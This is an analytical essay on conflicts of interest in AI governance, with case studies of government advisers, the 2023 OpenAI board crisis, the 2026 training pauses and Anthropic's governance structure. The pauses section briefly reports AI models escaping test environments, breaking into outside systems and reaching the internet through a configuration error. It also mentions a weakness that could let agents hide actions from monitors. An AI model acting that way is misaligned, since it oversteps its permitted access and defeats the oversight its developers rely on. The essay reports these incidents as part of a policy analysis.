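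Sacks's side calls the conflict of interest story false. Hoffman told The New York Times that Sacks had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI company he should sell, and that government work had cost him money. Fortune reports his claim that he lost significant wealth by selling early. He may well have, since several kinds of AI investment rose sharply in 2025. But a costly sale shows only that he gave up part of his stake, and is little evidence about the part he kept.

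The ethics office's view is hard to confirm. The White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted the office but that the decision was its own. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier, and Warren asked in her letter whether the consultation came before or after the firing and what the office had advised.

The members of Congress also asked how many days Sacks had worked. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached 130 days on 25 July 2025. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit. Working exactly half of every five-day week for a year comes to 130 days, so the arrangement was possible, but answering one email that took more than trivial effort on a Silicon Valley day would have put him over. Neither Sacks nor the White House had published a count.

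Sacks stepped down in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special Government employee, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House had named the council's first members the day before in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). He can now make recommendations on technology well beyond AI. If he needs another waiver as a member of an advisory committee, the government can apply the more generous test and argue that it needs him, however large his stake.

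In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has no background in the technology industry, and that Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise the president on AI. So the government did not need an AI investor in the post, though it still took advice from people with large stakes in AI.

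The two czars' opinions also suggest that a person's holdings can be a poor guide to their views. Sacks, the investor, has endorsed the idea of a slowdown in AI development, while Clayton has argued against a pause, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton cites competition with other countries, which would continue even if he sold any shares he held.

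### Ian Hogarth and the UK taskforce

In June 2023, the UK government wanted an AI expert quickly and chose Ian Hogarth to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce had £100 million to study the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI startups, including Anthropic. Two months earlier, he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race toward "God-like AI".

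The government announced that the taskforce chair had agreed to measures to manage his conflicts of interest. He would give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. Both categories had to be covered because a chair who owned part of a developer might go easy on its systems, and one who owned part of a safety company might exaggerate the danger or recommend its product.

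The undertaking did not extend to every company that used AI, and Hogarth remained a partner in a venture capital firm. The UK government therefore distinguished, much as the White House later did for Sacks, between companies that build the leading systems and companies that use them. This distinction suited Hogarth's job better, because he was to test the leading systems, whereas Sacks advised on policy for the whole industry. Within months the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier developers' models. The episode suggests that a government that needs an expert urgently can still get them to sell their most troublesome holdings first.

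### Henry Paulson and Goldman Sachs

Paulson was chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs until he became Treasury secretary in July 2006. He sold roughly $500 million in Goldman shares and could defer the tax on his gains. He also agreed to stay out of matters in which Goldman was a party, so for two years both divestment and recusal applied to him.

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. Goldman was one of AIG's largest trading partners. The day after the rescue, Paulson got a waiver that let him deal with Goldman directly. Government lawyers reasoned that the government's need for him outweighed the concern that people might question his impartiality. His calendars show about two dozen calls with Goldman's new chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, during the week of the rescue.

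Goldman received $12.9 billion from AIG after the rescue, and critics suspected that Paulson had helped his old firm. But large European banks received similar payments, and the Federal Reserve, which made the loan, had its own reasons to prevent a wider collapse. Paulson had also sold his Goldman shares two years earlier, so he had no stock that could gain from a rescue. His friendships and his banker's view of the world could still influence his decisions, but the waiver would have been much more dangerous if he had also kept a $500 million stake in the firm.

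### Moncef Slaoui and the Covid vaccines

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at the drug company GSK, became chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine program, in May 2020. He was a director of Moderna, which was already developing a Covid vaccine with federal money. He left the board and sold Moderna stock options worth about $12 million. Moderna's share price had jumped on early trial results just after his appointment became public, and he promised to donate the resulting gain to cancer research.

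Moncef Slaoui, chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine program, would not sell about $10 million in GSK shares, which he described as his retirement savings. The government hired him as a contractor for $1, so the conflict-of-interest statute for employees did not apply to him. He agreed to donate any rise in the shares' value during his service.

That promise still left him with a financial reason to avoid decisions that would hurt GSK. If the company's shares rose by 20%, he would give away the $2 million gain, but if they fell by 20%, he would lose $2 million himself. In July 2020 the program agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine.

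The outcome gives no sign that Slaoui's shares steered the program. Regulators authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines that December, while the Sanofi and GSK vaccine fell far behind. But a good outcome is weak evidence about a conflict of interest, because trial data largely decided which vaccine came first. Slaoui had much less room to favor a company than someone choosing between Options A and B in the trillion-dollar example, where nobody could run a trial beforehand.

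### Did urgency cause the exceptions?

| Person | Stake | Remedy | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Crypto and hundreds of technology companies | He and his firm sold over $200 million in crypto and large AI holdings | Two waivers and part-time status | He shaped AI policy while keeping 449 AI-linked investments |
| Hogarth | Dozens of AI startups | Agreed to give up holdings in model builders and safety companies | Other investments fell outside the undertaking | The taskforce became a public testing institute |
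| Paulson | About $500 million in Goldman shares | Sold them and stayed out of Goldman matters | Waiver during the 2008 crisis | He dealt with Goldman without owning its shares |
| Slaoui | About $12 million in Moderna options and $10 million in GSK shares | Sold the options | Contractor status, GSK shares kept | Two other companies' vaccines came first |

One explanation is that governments make exceptions when they urgently need scarce expertise, which is also when the stakes are highest. Paulson's case fits best. His recusal lasted through two ordinary years, and the government lifted it in the week when a decision about Goldman could matter most. Slaoui's case also fits, because he refused to sell his shares during a pandemic and still got the job.

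Urgency explains Sacks's case less well, because neither AI nor crypto policy was in an emergency in early 2025. The government made the exception mainly because he wanted to keep his firm, and it designed the job around that. Hogarth was urgently wanted and people with his skills were scarce, but he still agreed to sell. Bargaining power may explain the four cases better than urgency does. A person can demand an exception when the government believes it has no substitute for them, and an emergency is one of several possible reasons for that belief.

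Four famous cases also cannot show how often this happens, because officials who sell everything and never need a waiver rarely make the news. But the cases do suggest that a board should negotiate with an AI executive before she becomes indispensable, when it can ask the most of her. Paulson's sale shows how much early divestment can help if the board later needs to make an exception.

### The case for waivers

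The best defense of a waiver is that excluding the best-informed person can do more harm than her bias would. Suppose an expert would make the right choice in 80 of 100 decisions if she had no conflict of interest, and a disinterested replacement who knows less would do so in 60. If her stake makes her get 10 more decisions wrong, she still gets 70 right and the public is better off with her, but if it makes her get 30 more wrong, she gets only 50 right and the replacement is better. Nobody can measure these numbers well, but the example shows how a rule against every conflict could do harm, especially in a crisis that leaves a newcomer no time to learn.

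Fortune made the point less formally, asking whether readers would rather have AI policy run by an experienced investor like Sacks or by someone like the late Senator Orrin Hatch, who at 84 asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money.

Governments have more choices than these two. They can require an expert to sell conflicting holdings first, as the UK did with Hogarth, or have the expert brief a disinterested official who makes the decision. The simple count also treats all mistakes as equal. A newcomer may err in either direction, but mistakes caused by a financial stake will tend to favor the person who holds it. Later officials can correct that pattern in an ordinary policy, but they may never get the chance after a decisive action.

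The White House's legal argument for Sacks's waivers was that his remaining stake was too small to matter. His supporters stressed his expertise, but the waivers also did not rest on the government's need for him. An AI chief executive with nearly all her wealth in her company could not plausibly call her stake too small to matter. Her board would have to argue openly that it needed her despite the conflict, and explain why nobody else would do.

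### What outsiders need in order to check a waiver

A government that grants a waiver is asking the public to accept its judgment about someone's finances, so the public needs the facts behind that judgment. Sacks's waiver is online, but many of those facts are missing.

| Fact | Why it matters | What the public learned about Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each remaining stake | Shows how much he could gain | A percentage for some crypto holdings, but no dollar values |
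| Date of each sale | Shows whether he still owned an asset when he worked on it | No dates for Meta, Amazon and others |
| How the government classified each company | Shows what it left out of its count | Labels that put 438 AI-linked companies under software or hardware |
| Matters he had to avoid | Shows whether the waiver has limits | No list of recusals |
| The ethics office's advice | Shows whether anyone independent agreed | That the White House had consulted the office |
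| Days worked | Shows whether he still qualified as temporary | No count |

The White House's *Public Disclosures* page has a section for waivers, but anyone who wants an official's financial disclosure report must request it on a form. When Warren wrote in May 2025, Sacks's report was not public, so nobody outside the government could check the percentage in his waiver.

Earlier practice shows that some of this is easy to publish. The Office of Government Ethics' *Pledge Waivers (E.O. 13989)* lists exceptions to the Biden administration's ethics pledge, with the dates agencies issued and posted each waiver. Agencies posted most of them within a few days. A White House chart (2023) also states limits on waivers. One adviser, Aviva Aron-Dine, could work on matters involving her former employer, a nonprofit research center, but not on contracts or grants that directly affected its finances.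 These waivers dealt mostly with past jobs and clients, which are simpler to describe than hundreds of private investments, but the same format would work for both.

Private companies may not want full disclosure because it would show outsiders what their shares are worth, and an expert may decline the job rather than disclose a large portfolio. Publishing values in broad bands, such as $10 million to $50 million, would reduce both problems and still show whether a stake is trivial.

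A company board has a further difficulty, because publishing a waiver for one decision could reveal that decision. If the trillion-dollar company announced that its chief executive was allowed to vote on stopping all rivals, the rivals would learn of the vote within minutes. The board could avoid this by publishing a standing policy long before any such vote, stating the value of her stake, the kinds of decision she may join and who can refuse her permission.

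## Why do the tools fail when the whole organization benefits?

Suppose the chief executive in the trillion-dollar example has done everything a strict board could ask. She sold her shares a year ago, put the money into government debt and takes her salary in cash. She has no stake, so she needs no waiver. But if the board chooses Option A and stops all rivals, her company still gains $200 billion, and she still runs it.

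The argument that divestment, recusal and blind trusts fail in this situation has five premises:

1. The tools deal only with a person's own assets.
2. The organization's gain still reaches that person through pay, future stock grants, position and duty to the company.
3. The colleagues who inform her share the gain.
4. Anyone who replaces her shares it too.
5. The people who must carry out her decision can refuse.

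Premises 1 to 4, which are about bias, together imply that a company cannot reach an unbiased decision from within. Premise 5 is about power. If it is true, a board could find a perfectly disinterested decision-maker and still be unable to enforce her decision.

### What the tools leave in place

Divestment and blind trusts deal only with personal assets. If all five directors with a financial stake in the outcome sold it, the company would still stand to gain $200 billion. Recusal goes further because it removes a person from the decision along with all her interests, including loyalty to her employer. It fails only if her replacement has the same loyalty, so its value depends on where the board looks for a replacement.

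Future pay is the easiest part of the remaining interest to measure. Suppose the board grants the chief executive 0.1% of the company in stock each year, and each grant is worth $1 billion today but would be worth $1.2 billion after Option A. She would gain $200 million a year from choosing Option A, even if she owned no shares when she chose it. Paying her in cash would remove this incentive.

The conflict of interest created by her job is harder to remove. After Option A, she would lead the only company with the most capable AI. After Option B, a year-long halt, she might lead a company that had fallen behind, and its investors might want to replace her. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Any leader who stopped the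 releases would know that investors were likely to object.

She also owes the company a legal duty. At a public benefit corporation, that duty leaves directors some room to put the public first, though they may still prefer not to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the same prospectus that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

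All of this is worth much less to her than the shares were. Selling them reduced her gain under Option A from $2 billion to perhaps $200 million a year, or to nothing if the board pays her only in cash. So even here the tools remove much of her conflict of interest. Her remaining motives are mostly ambition and loyalty, which conflict-of-interest rules usually ignore, but her loyalty is to a company with $200 billion at stake.

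### When the law treats an employer's interest as one's own

The US federal conflict-of-interest statute, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, treats the financial interests of an official's outside employer, or of an organization she helps direct, as her own. It does the same for anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job, even if they have not yet paid her. These interests count whether or not she owns any shares.

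Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations* that a nonprofit does not have a financial interest in a policy merely because it spends money arguing for or against it. But if the nonprofit does have a financial interest in the matter, an official who sits on its board must recuse herself.

If the same clause applied to AI companies, the chief executive who had sold everything and the two directors without stock would still have a conflict over Option A, because their company would gain $200 billion. The clause could also cover the directors of a nonprofit that owns part of a developer. OpenAI's nonprofit held about 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. A nonprofit with that share of the trillion-dollar company would gain $52 billion from Option A.

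An official with this kind of conflict can resign from the outside employer and keep her government post, but an AI executive would have to leave the same employer whose decision she is making. By the federal standard, her job is itself the conflict, and she can end the conflict only by giving up the job or the decision.

This standard would be absurd in ordinary business, because every manager at a car company would have a conflict in every decision about its cars. Governments don't apply it to themselves either. Officials often decide matters that enlarge their own agencies' budgets, and ethics offices don't treat that as an offense. The clause exists because an official owes her judgment to the public, and an outside employer may pull her away from that duty. It therefore fits AI executives only when they decide on everyone's behalf, as they would in a decisive action. They might object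 that nobody appointed them to do that. If so, someone else should decide, and the executives still have a conflict until someone else does.

### Jesse Gelsinger and institutional conflicts in medicine

Medical ethicists call this problem an institutional conflict of interest, and the death of Jesse Gelsinger is their best-known example. Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial that tested safety and was not expected to cure him. Researchers gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, and he died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

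James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo. It paid for about a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to the institute's discoveries. Wilson and the university both held equity in Genovo. When another company bought Genovo the next year, Wilson reportedly received stock worth about $13.5 million and the university about $1.4 million.

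The Food and Drug Administration found serious faults in the trial. The researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported side effects in earlier patients, and their consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. Nobody proved that money caused any of these faults, and the university settled the government's claims in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing.

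The university had reviewed Wilson's stake in Genovo and allowed it under conditions. But the reviewers worked for an institution that also held equity in the company. If Wilson had sold all his shares before the trial, the university would still have had its own, along with a research institute that relied on Genovo's money.

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine committee said an institutional conflict exists when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, could unduly influence decisions about its primary interests. It recommended that the governing boards of medical institutions set up standing committees on these conflicts. No member should have a relevant conflict, and at least one should be an outsider with relevant expertise. Each committee would report to its full board every year, and the board would publish the report without confidential details. The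 Institute of Medicine also wanted the National Institutes of Health to write rules on institutional conflicts for the research institutions it funds.

A task force of the Association of American Medical Colleges had gone further in 2002, proposing that an institution with a significant financial interest in a trial on human subjects should normally not conduct it. Hospitals can follow this advice because another hospital can usually run the trial. A frontier developer can't pass the choice between Options A and B to another developer, because that developer would have its own stake in the choice.

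### Advisers and successors

Even a chief executive who owns no shares depends on her staff for the facts. Suppose the true chance that Option A causes a disaster is 10%, and her twenty advisers, all of whom own stock, each halve the estimate without noticing. Averaging their guesses will cancel much of the variation between them, but the average will still be about 5%. She will hear twenty experts roughly agree and feel surer of the wrong figure than if she had asked one.

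*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real case of staff dismissing warnings. Automated monitors had flagged flaws in some of the company's training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Haste may explain this better than stock ownership does, since the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them.

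Outside reviewers can find problems that insiders miss. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

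People who share in a company's gains do sometimes speak against it. Anthropic published its own reviewers' mistakes. Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026) notes that two former Anthropic scientists warned that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity. But they had already left the company, and a board that must decide in a week needs to hear such warnings from people who still work there.

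The claim that any replacement shares the gain is the weakest of the five. It is true of the people a board can appoint fastest, such as Greg Brockman at OpenAI, who has a large stake himself. But a board can also hire an outsider for a fixed fee, which is one reason directors could seldom rely on the rule of necessity. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it put the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge. Two days later it replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. He held the job for only about three days because almost the entire staff threatened to quit.

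### OpenAI's staff against its board

Four directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held no equity in OpenAI, so in that respect they were the kind of directors that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to produce. The four directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.

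Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and of the four directors only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the investors completed it after he returned.

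But the letter fits other explanations too. The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done, so even an employee without shares had little reason to side with them. Many employees were loyal to him or feared that the company would collapse, and it must have been hard not to sign once most colleagues had. The signatories also claimed to be defending the mission, and complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed the letter.

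The dispute was also not mainly about a safety measure. In 2026 Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. More of the staff might have supported the directors if they had halted a dangerous system and published their evidence.

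Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, see a wider problem in directors who can override investors and answer to nobody. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they note that critics usually expect such directors to do too little, because they have to placate investors, founders and employees who hold equity. They argue that such directors can also do too much and defeat their own purpose. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, but Altman ended up back in charge, and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

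The paper's other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it gave independent directors power over the brand's social mission but kept control of operations and finance. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) In both cases the directors had the formal power to decide, but other people controlled what they needed to carry out the decision.

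Employees would have more power over some decisions than others. Option A needs skilled people to operate the new system, so staff could stop it by refusing to work. Option B needs only a few people to switch a system off, and a strike would just extend the halt. But the halt lasts a year, and at any point staff could threaten to join a rival unless the board ended it. Employees at OpenAI have used their influence since 2023. Lovely (2026) describes another such episode in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drawing on internal Slack messages.

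### The training pauses of 2026

Employees and leaders with stock do not always seem to resist a costly halt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside computers during tests. Both companies suspended valuable work that year.

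| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the training environments it was using | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training | Several weeks for most of the training |
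| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of OpenAI's pauses. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest run once the run met new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and ended on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

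The companies have said little about who decided. In its August post, OpenAI did not name any director, executive or committee that had ordered the pause. Anthropic said its security team started the company-wide effort in April to strengthen its defenses. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra by saying the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. People with large stakes evidently accepted these costs, but the public cannot tell whether anyone without a stake made them.

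Neither company published a total cost. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. That was the day before its annual developers' conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. But OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, so its customers had something else to buy.

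OpenAI was under pressure from several directions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's own safety policy had committed it to pause development at the Critical level. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, and it and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might not welcome another break-in. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

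Freedman's point complicates the lesson of 2023. The employees of a frontier developer do not all want the same thing, even if they all own its stock. They can refuse to go along with recklessness as well as with restraint, and a company that depends on safety researchers may have to slow down to keep them.

The cynical view that caution is a way to sell products may explain some public warnings, but it does not explain well why 150 engineers were moved away from products or a finished model was withdrawn. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

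Altman also gave up a stock market listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment. That could be another sacrifice, but the market was volatile, and OpenAI had reportedly been considering since June whether to delay until 2027. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible case that it can control them.

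The pauses show that people with a stake in a company will sometimes stop its work. They are weaker evidence about a decisive action, partly because they were short. If a year-long halt cost the trillion-dollar company $100 billion, a two-week halt would cost about $4 billion at the same rate. A company might accept that and still refuse to give up its lead. The pauses also served the companies' interests, because a model that breaks into other people's computers brings lawsuits and drives customers away.

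Anthropic's work in April is better evidence of independent judgment, since it began before the summer's incidents became public. But it too protected something the company valued, because one aim was to stop attackers from stealing its models.

One of OpenAI's new rules relies less on anyone's judgment under pressure. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people on call may own stock, but they don't have to weigh the company's lead against the danger, because OpenAI has already made that decision.

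### Anthropic's February 2026 policy change

Anthropic once made a broader promise of this kind. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, it committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

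Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

The change suited the company's finances. *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month. Investors would presumably pay less for a company that had promised to stop while its rivals continued. The timing does not prove that money drove the decision. Fried and Reiter, who have no apparent stake in Anthropic, make a similar argument. They expect little social benefit from public-minded directors at one or two firms, because other firms will rush to take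 the opportunities those firms give up.

The reason for the new policy may therefore be sound, but the policy changes what disinterested directors can do. A director previously had to ask whether the company could control its model. Now she must also ask how far ahead the company is, which makes its competitive position part of the safety rule. She would have to consider that position even if she sold all her shares, and her information about it would come mostly from colleagues, many of whom own stock.

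Anthropic has since separated two kinds of "pacing", its word for slowing down. It will put safety before speed in its own work when the two conflict, but it wants governments and the industry to coordinate any slowdown across the field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The pauses of 2026 are consistent with that, because Anthropic suspended particular tests and training tasks, and most soon resumed.

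### Charles Wilson's General Motors argument

Anthropic reasons that the world is safer if a careful developer stays near the front, which implies that what keeps Anthropic competitive is also good for everyone else. Charles Wilson drew a similar link between General Motors and the country at his Senate hearing in January 1953. A senator asked whether he could make a decision that was very bad for General Motors if the country's interests required it. Wilson said he could, but that he could not conceive of one because the company was so big that its welfare went with the country's.

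He owned about $2.5 million in General Motors stock and at first resisted selling it. He then agreed, and the Senate confirmed him 77 to 6. The sale removed his stake, but presumably not a belief he had formed over decades at the company. He went on to run a department that bought large quantities of military equipment from General Motors.

Wilson's belief was often reasonable. General Motors employed hundreds of thousands of people, and a recession that hurt the country would usually hurt the company too. An AI leader's version could also be true, but only if her rivals are less careful than her company, one of them would probably take the lead if she stopped, and her company's progress doesn't provoke them to move faster.

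Some invented figures show how much depends on these conditions. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% if her company carries on, 2% if it halts for a year and keeps its lead, and 15% if it halts and a reckless rival overtakes it. Halting is then safer if the chance of being overtaken is below about 23%. If she estimates that chance at 40% when it is really 10%, she will carry on in the belief that she is protecting the world, and will make a disaster more likely.

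She is badly placed to make that estimate, because there is no record of similar halts to compare it with and much of her information about rivals comes from colleagues who would lose out from a halt. People who doubted that the company's success was good for the world were also less likely to join or stay, so she seldom has to defend that belief at work. If she has promised her wealth to charity, she may be even more convinced that the company's success is in everyone's interest.

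If the leaders of five rival developers each sincerely believe the world is safest with their own company in front, at least four of them are wrong. Selling their shares would not show which of them, if any, is right.

The company's interest also differs from the world's when the damage is more than the company can pay for. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too great for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

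The senator's question to Wilson is still worth asking AI executives. Wilson could not think of a decision that would be good for the country and bad for his company. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic can at least cite pauses of several weeks and a shelved model. A board could ask them to write down, before any crisis, what evidence would persuade them to halt for a year and let a rival overtake them.

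## Who could decide instead, and would that do more than removing personal stakes?

If five rival developers can each take the same decisive action alone, it happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile, even if the other four disagree. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises even when everyone means well, because all five make some error in judging the action and the most optimistic of them decides. A harmful action is therefore more likely than if only one developer could take it. Bostrom and his colleagues proposed that anyone in this position should give weight to what the group as a whole would choose, rather than rely only on their own estimate.

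### Five developers judge one harmful action

An example with invented figures can show how that remedy compares with removing financial stakes. Suppose the action's true value is −1, where a negative value means more harm than good. Each developer estimates this value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if its estimate is above 0.

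An unbiased developer acts by mistake when its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.87% of the time. If the prospect of profit adds 0.5 to its estimate, an error above 0.5 is enough, and the chance rises to 30.85%.

Each developer holds back 69.15% of the time with the bias and 84.13% of the time without it. If all five have the bias, the chance that they all hold back is 0.6915⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 84%. If the leaders of one developer sell their shares and lose the bias, the chance that at least one acts falls to about 81% (1 − 0.6915⁴ × 0.8413). If all five developers lose the bias, the chance falls to about 58% (1 − 0.8413⁵).

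Now suppose nobody may act unless at least three of the five developers agree. With the bias, the probability that exactly three favor the action is 10 × 0.3085³ × 0.6915², or 14.0%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three developers from five. The probability is 3.1% for exactly four and 0.3% for all five, so at least three agree about 17% of the time. Without the bias, at least three agree about 3% of the time.

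| Chance that the harmful action happens | All five have the bias | One loses it | All five lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer can act alone | 84% | 81% | 58% |
| Three of the five must agree | 17% | 13% | 3% |

In this example, requiring agreement reduces the danger much more than removing financial stakes does. But a vote only averages out errors that differ between the voters, and all five share the bias from profit. If profit added 1.5 to every estimate instead of 0.5, three of the five would agree to the harmful action 83% of the time, so a vote among people with large stakes can give almost no protection.

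Other shared errors have a similar effect. The developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and may use the same flawed safety test. If their errors were identical, the five estimates would amount to one, and under either rule the action would happen 31% of the time with the bias and 16% without it. Acting alone would then be less dangerous, and voting less useful, than the table suggests. Real developers' errors are presumably somewhere between independent and identical.

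If the action were instead good, with a true value of +1, and nobody had a bias, at least three of the five would favor it 97% of the time, so a majority rule would seldom block it. If all five had to agree, it would happen only 42% of the time. Giving everyone a veto lets the most pessimistic developer decide, which is the same problem in reverse. The example also leaves out the time it takes to reach agreement, which may make a good action come too late.

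Removing personal stakes matters more if only one developer can act, as in the trillion-dollar example. The developer's chance of acting by mistake falls from 31% to 16% when its leaders lose the bias, but the decision still depends on one fallible estimate.

### What a substitute would need

A substitute decision-maker can judge better than the chief executive only if the substitute has no personal or organizational stake in the outcome. The substitute also needs the power to bind the company, even when its founders, investors and staff object.

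A substitute decision-maker also needs independent information, because someone who learns about the new system only from the people who want to use it will probably repeat their mistakes. The substitute must also be able to act quickly. In the example, the board has one week, so a body that meets every quarter could not help.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust with world-altering AI decisions in mind. The company said in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict in its daily work, but that it had changed its governance because of "the potential for extreme events". The trust was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

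The trust's power comes from a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
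| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

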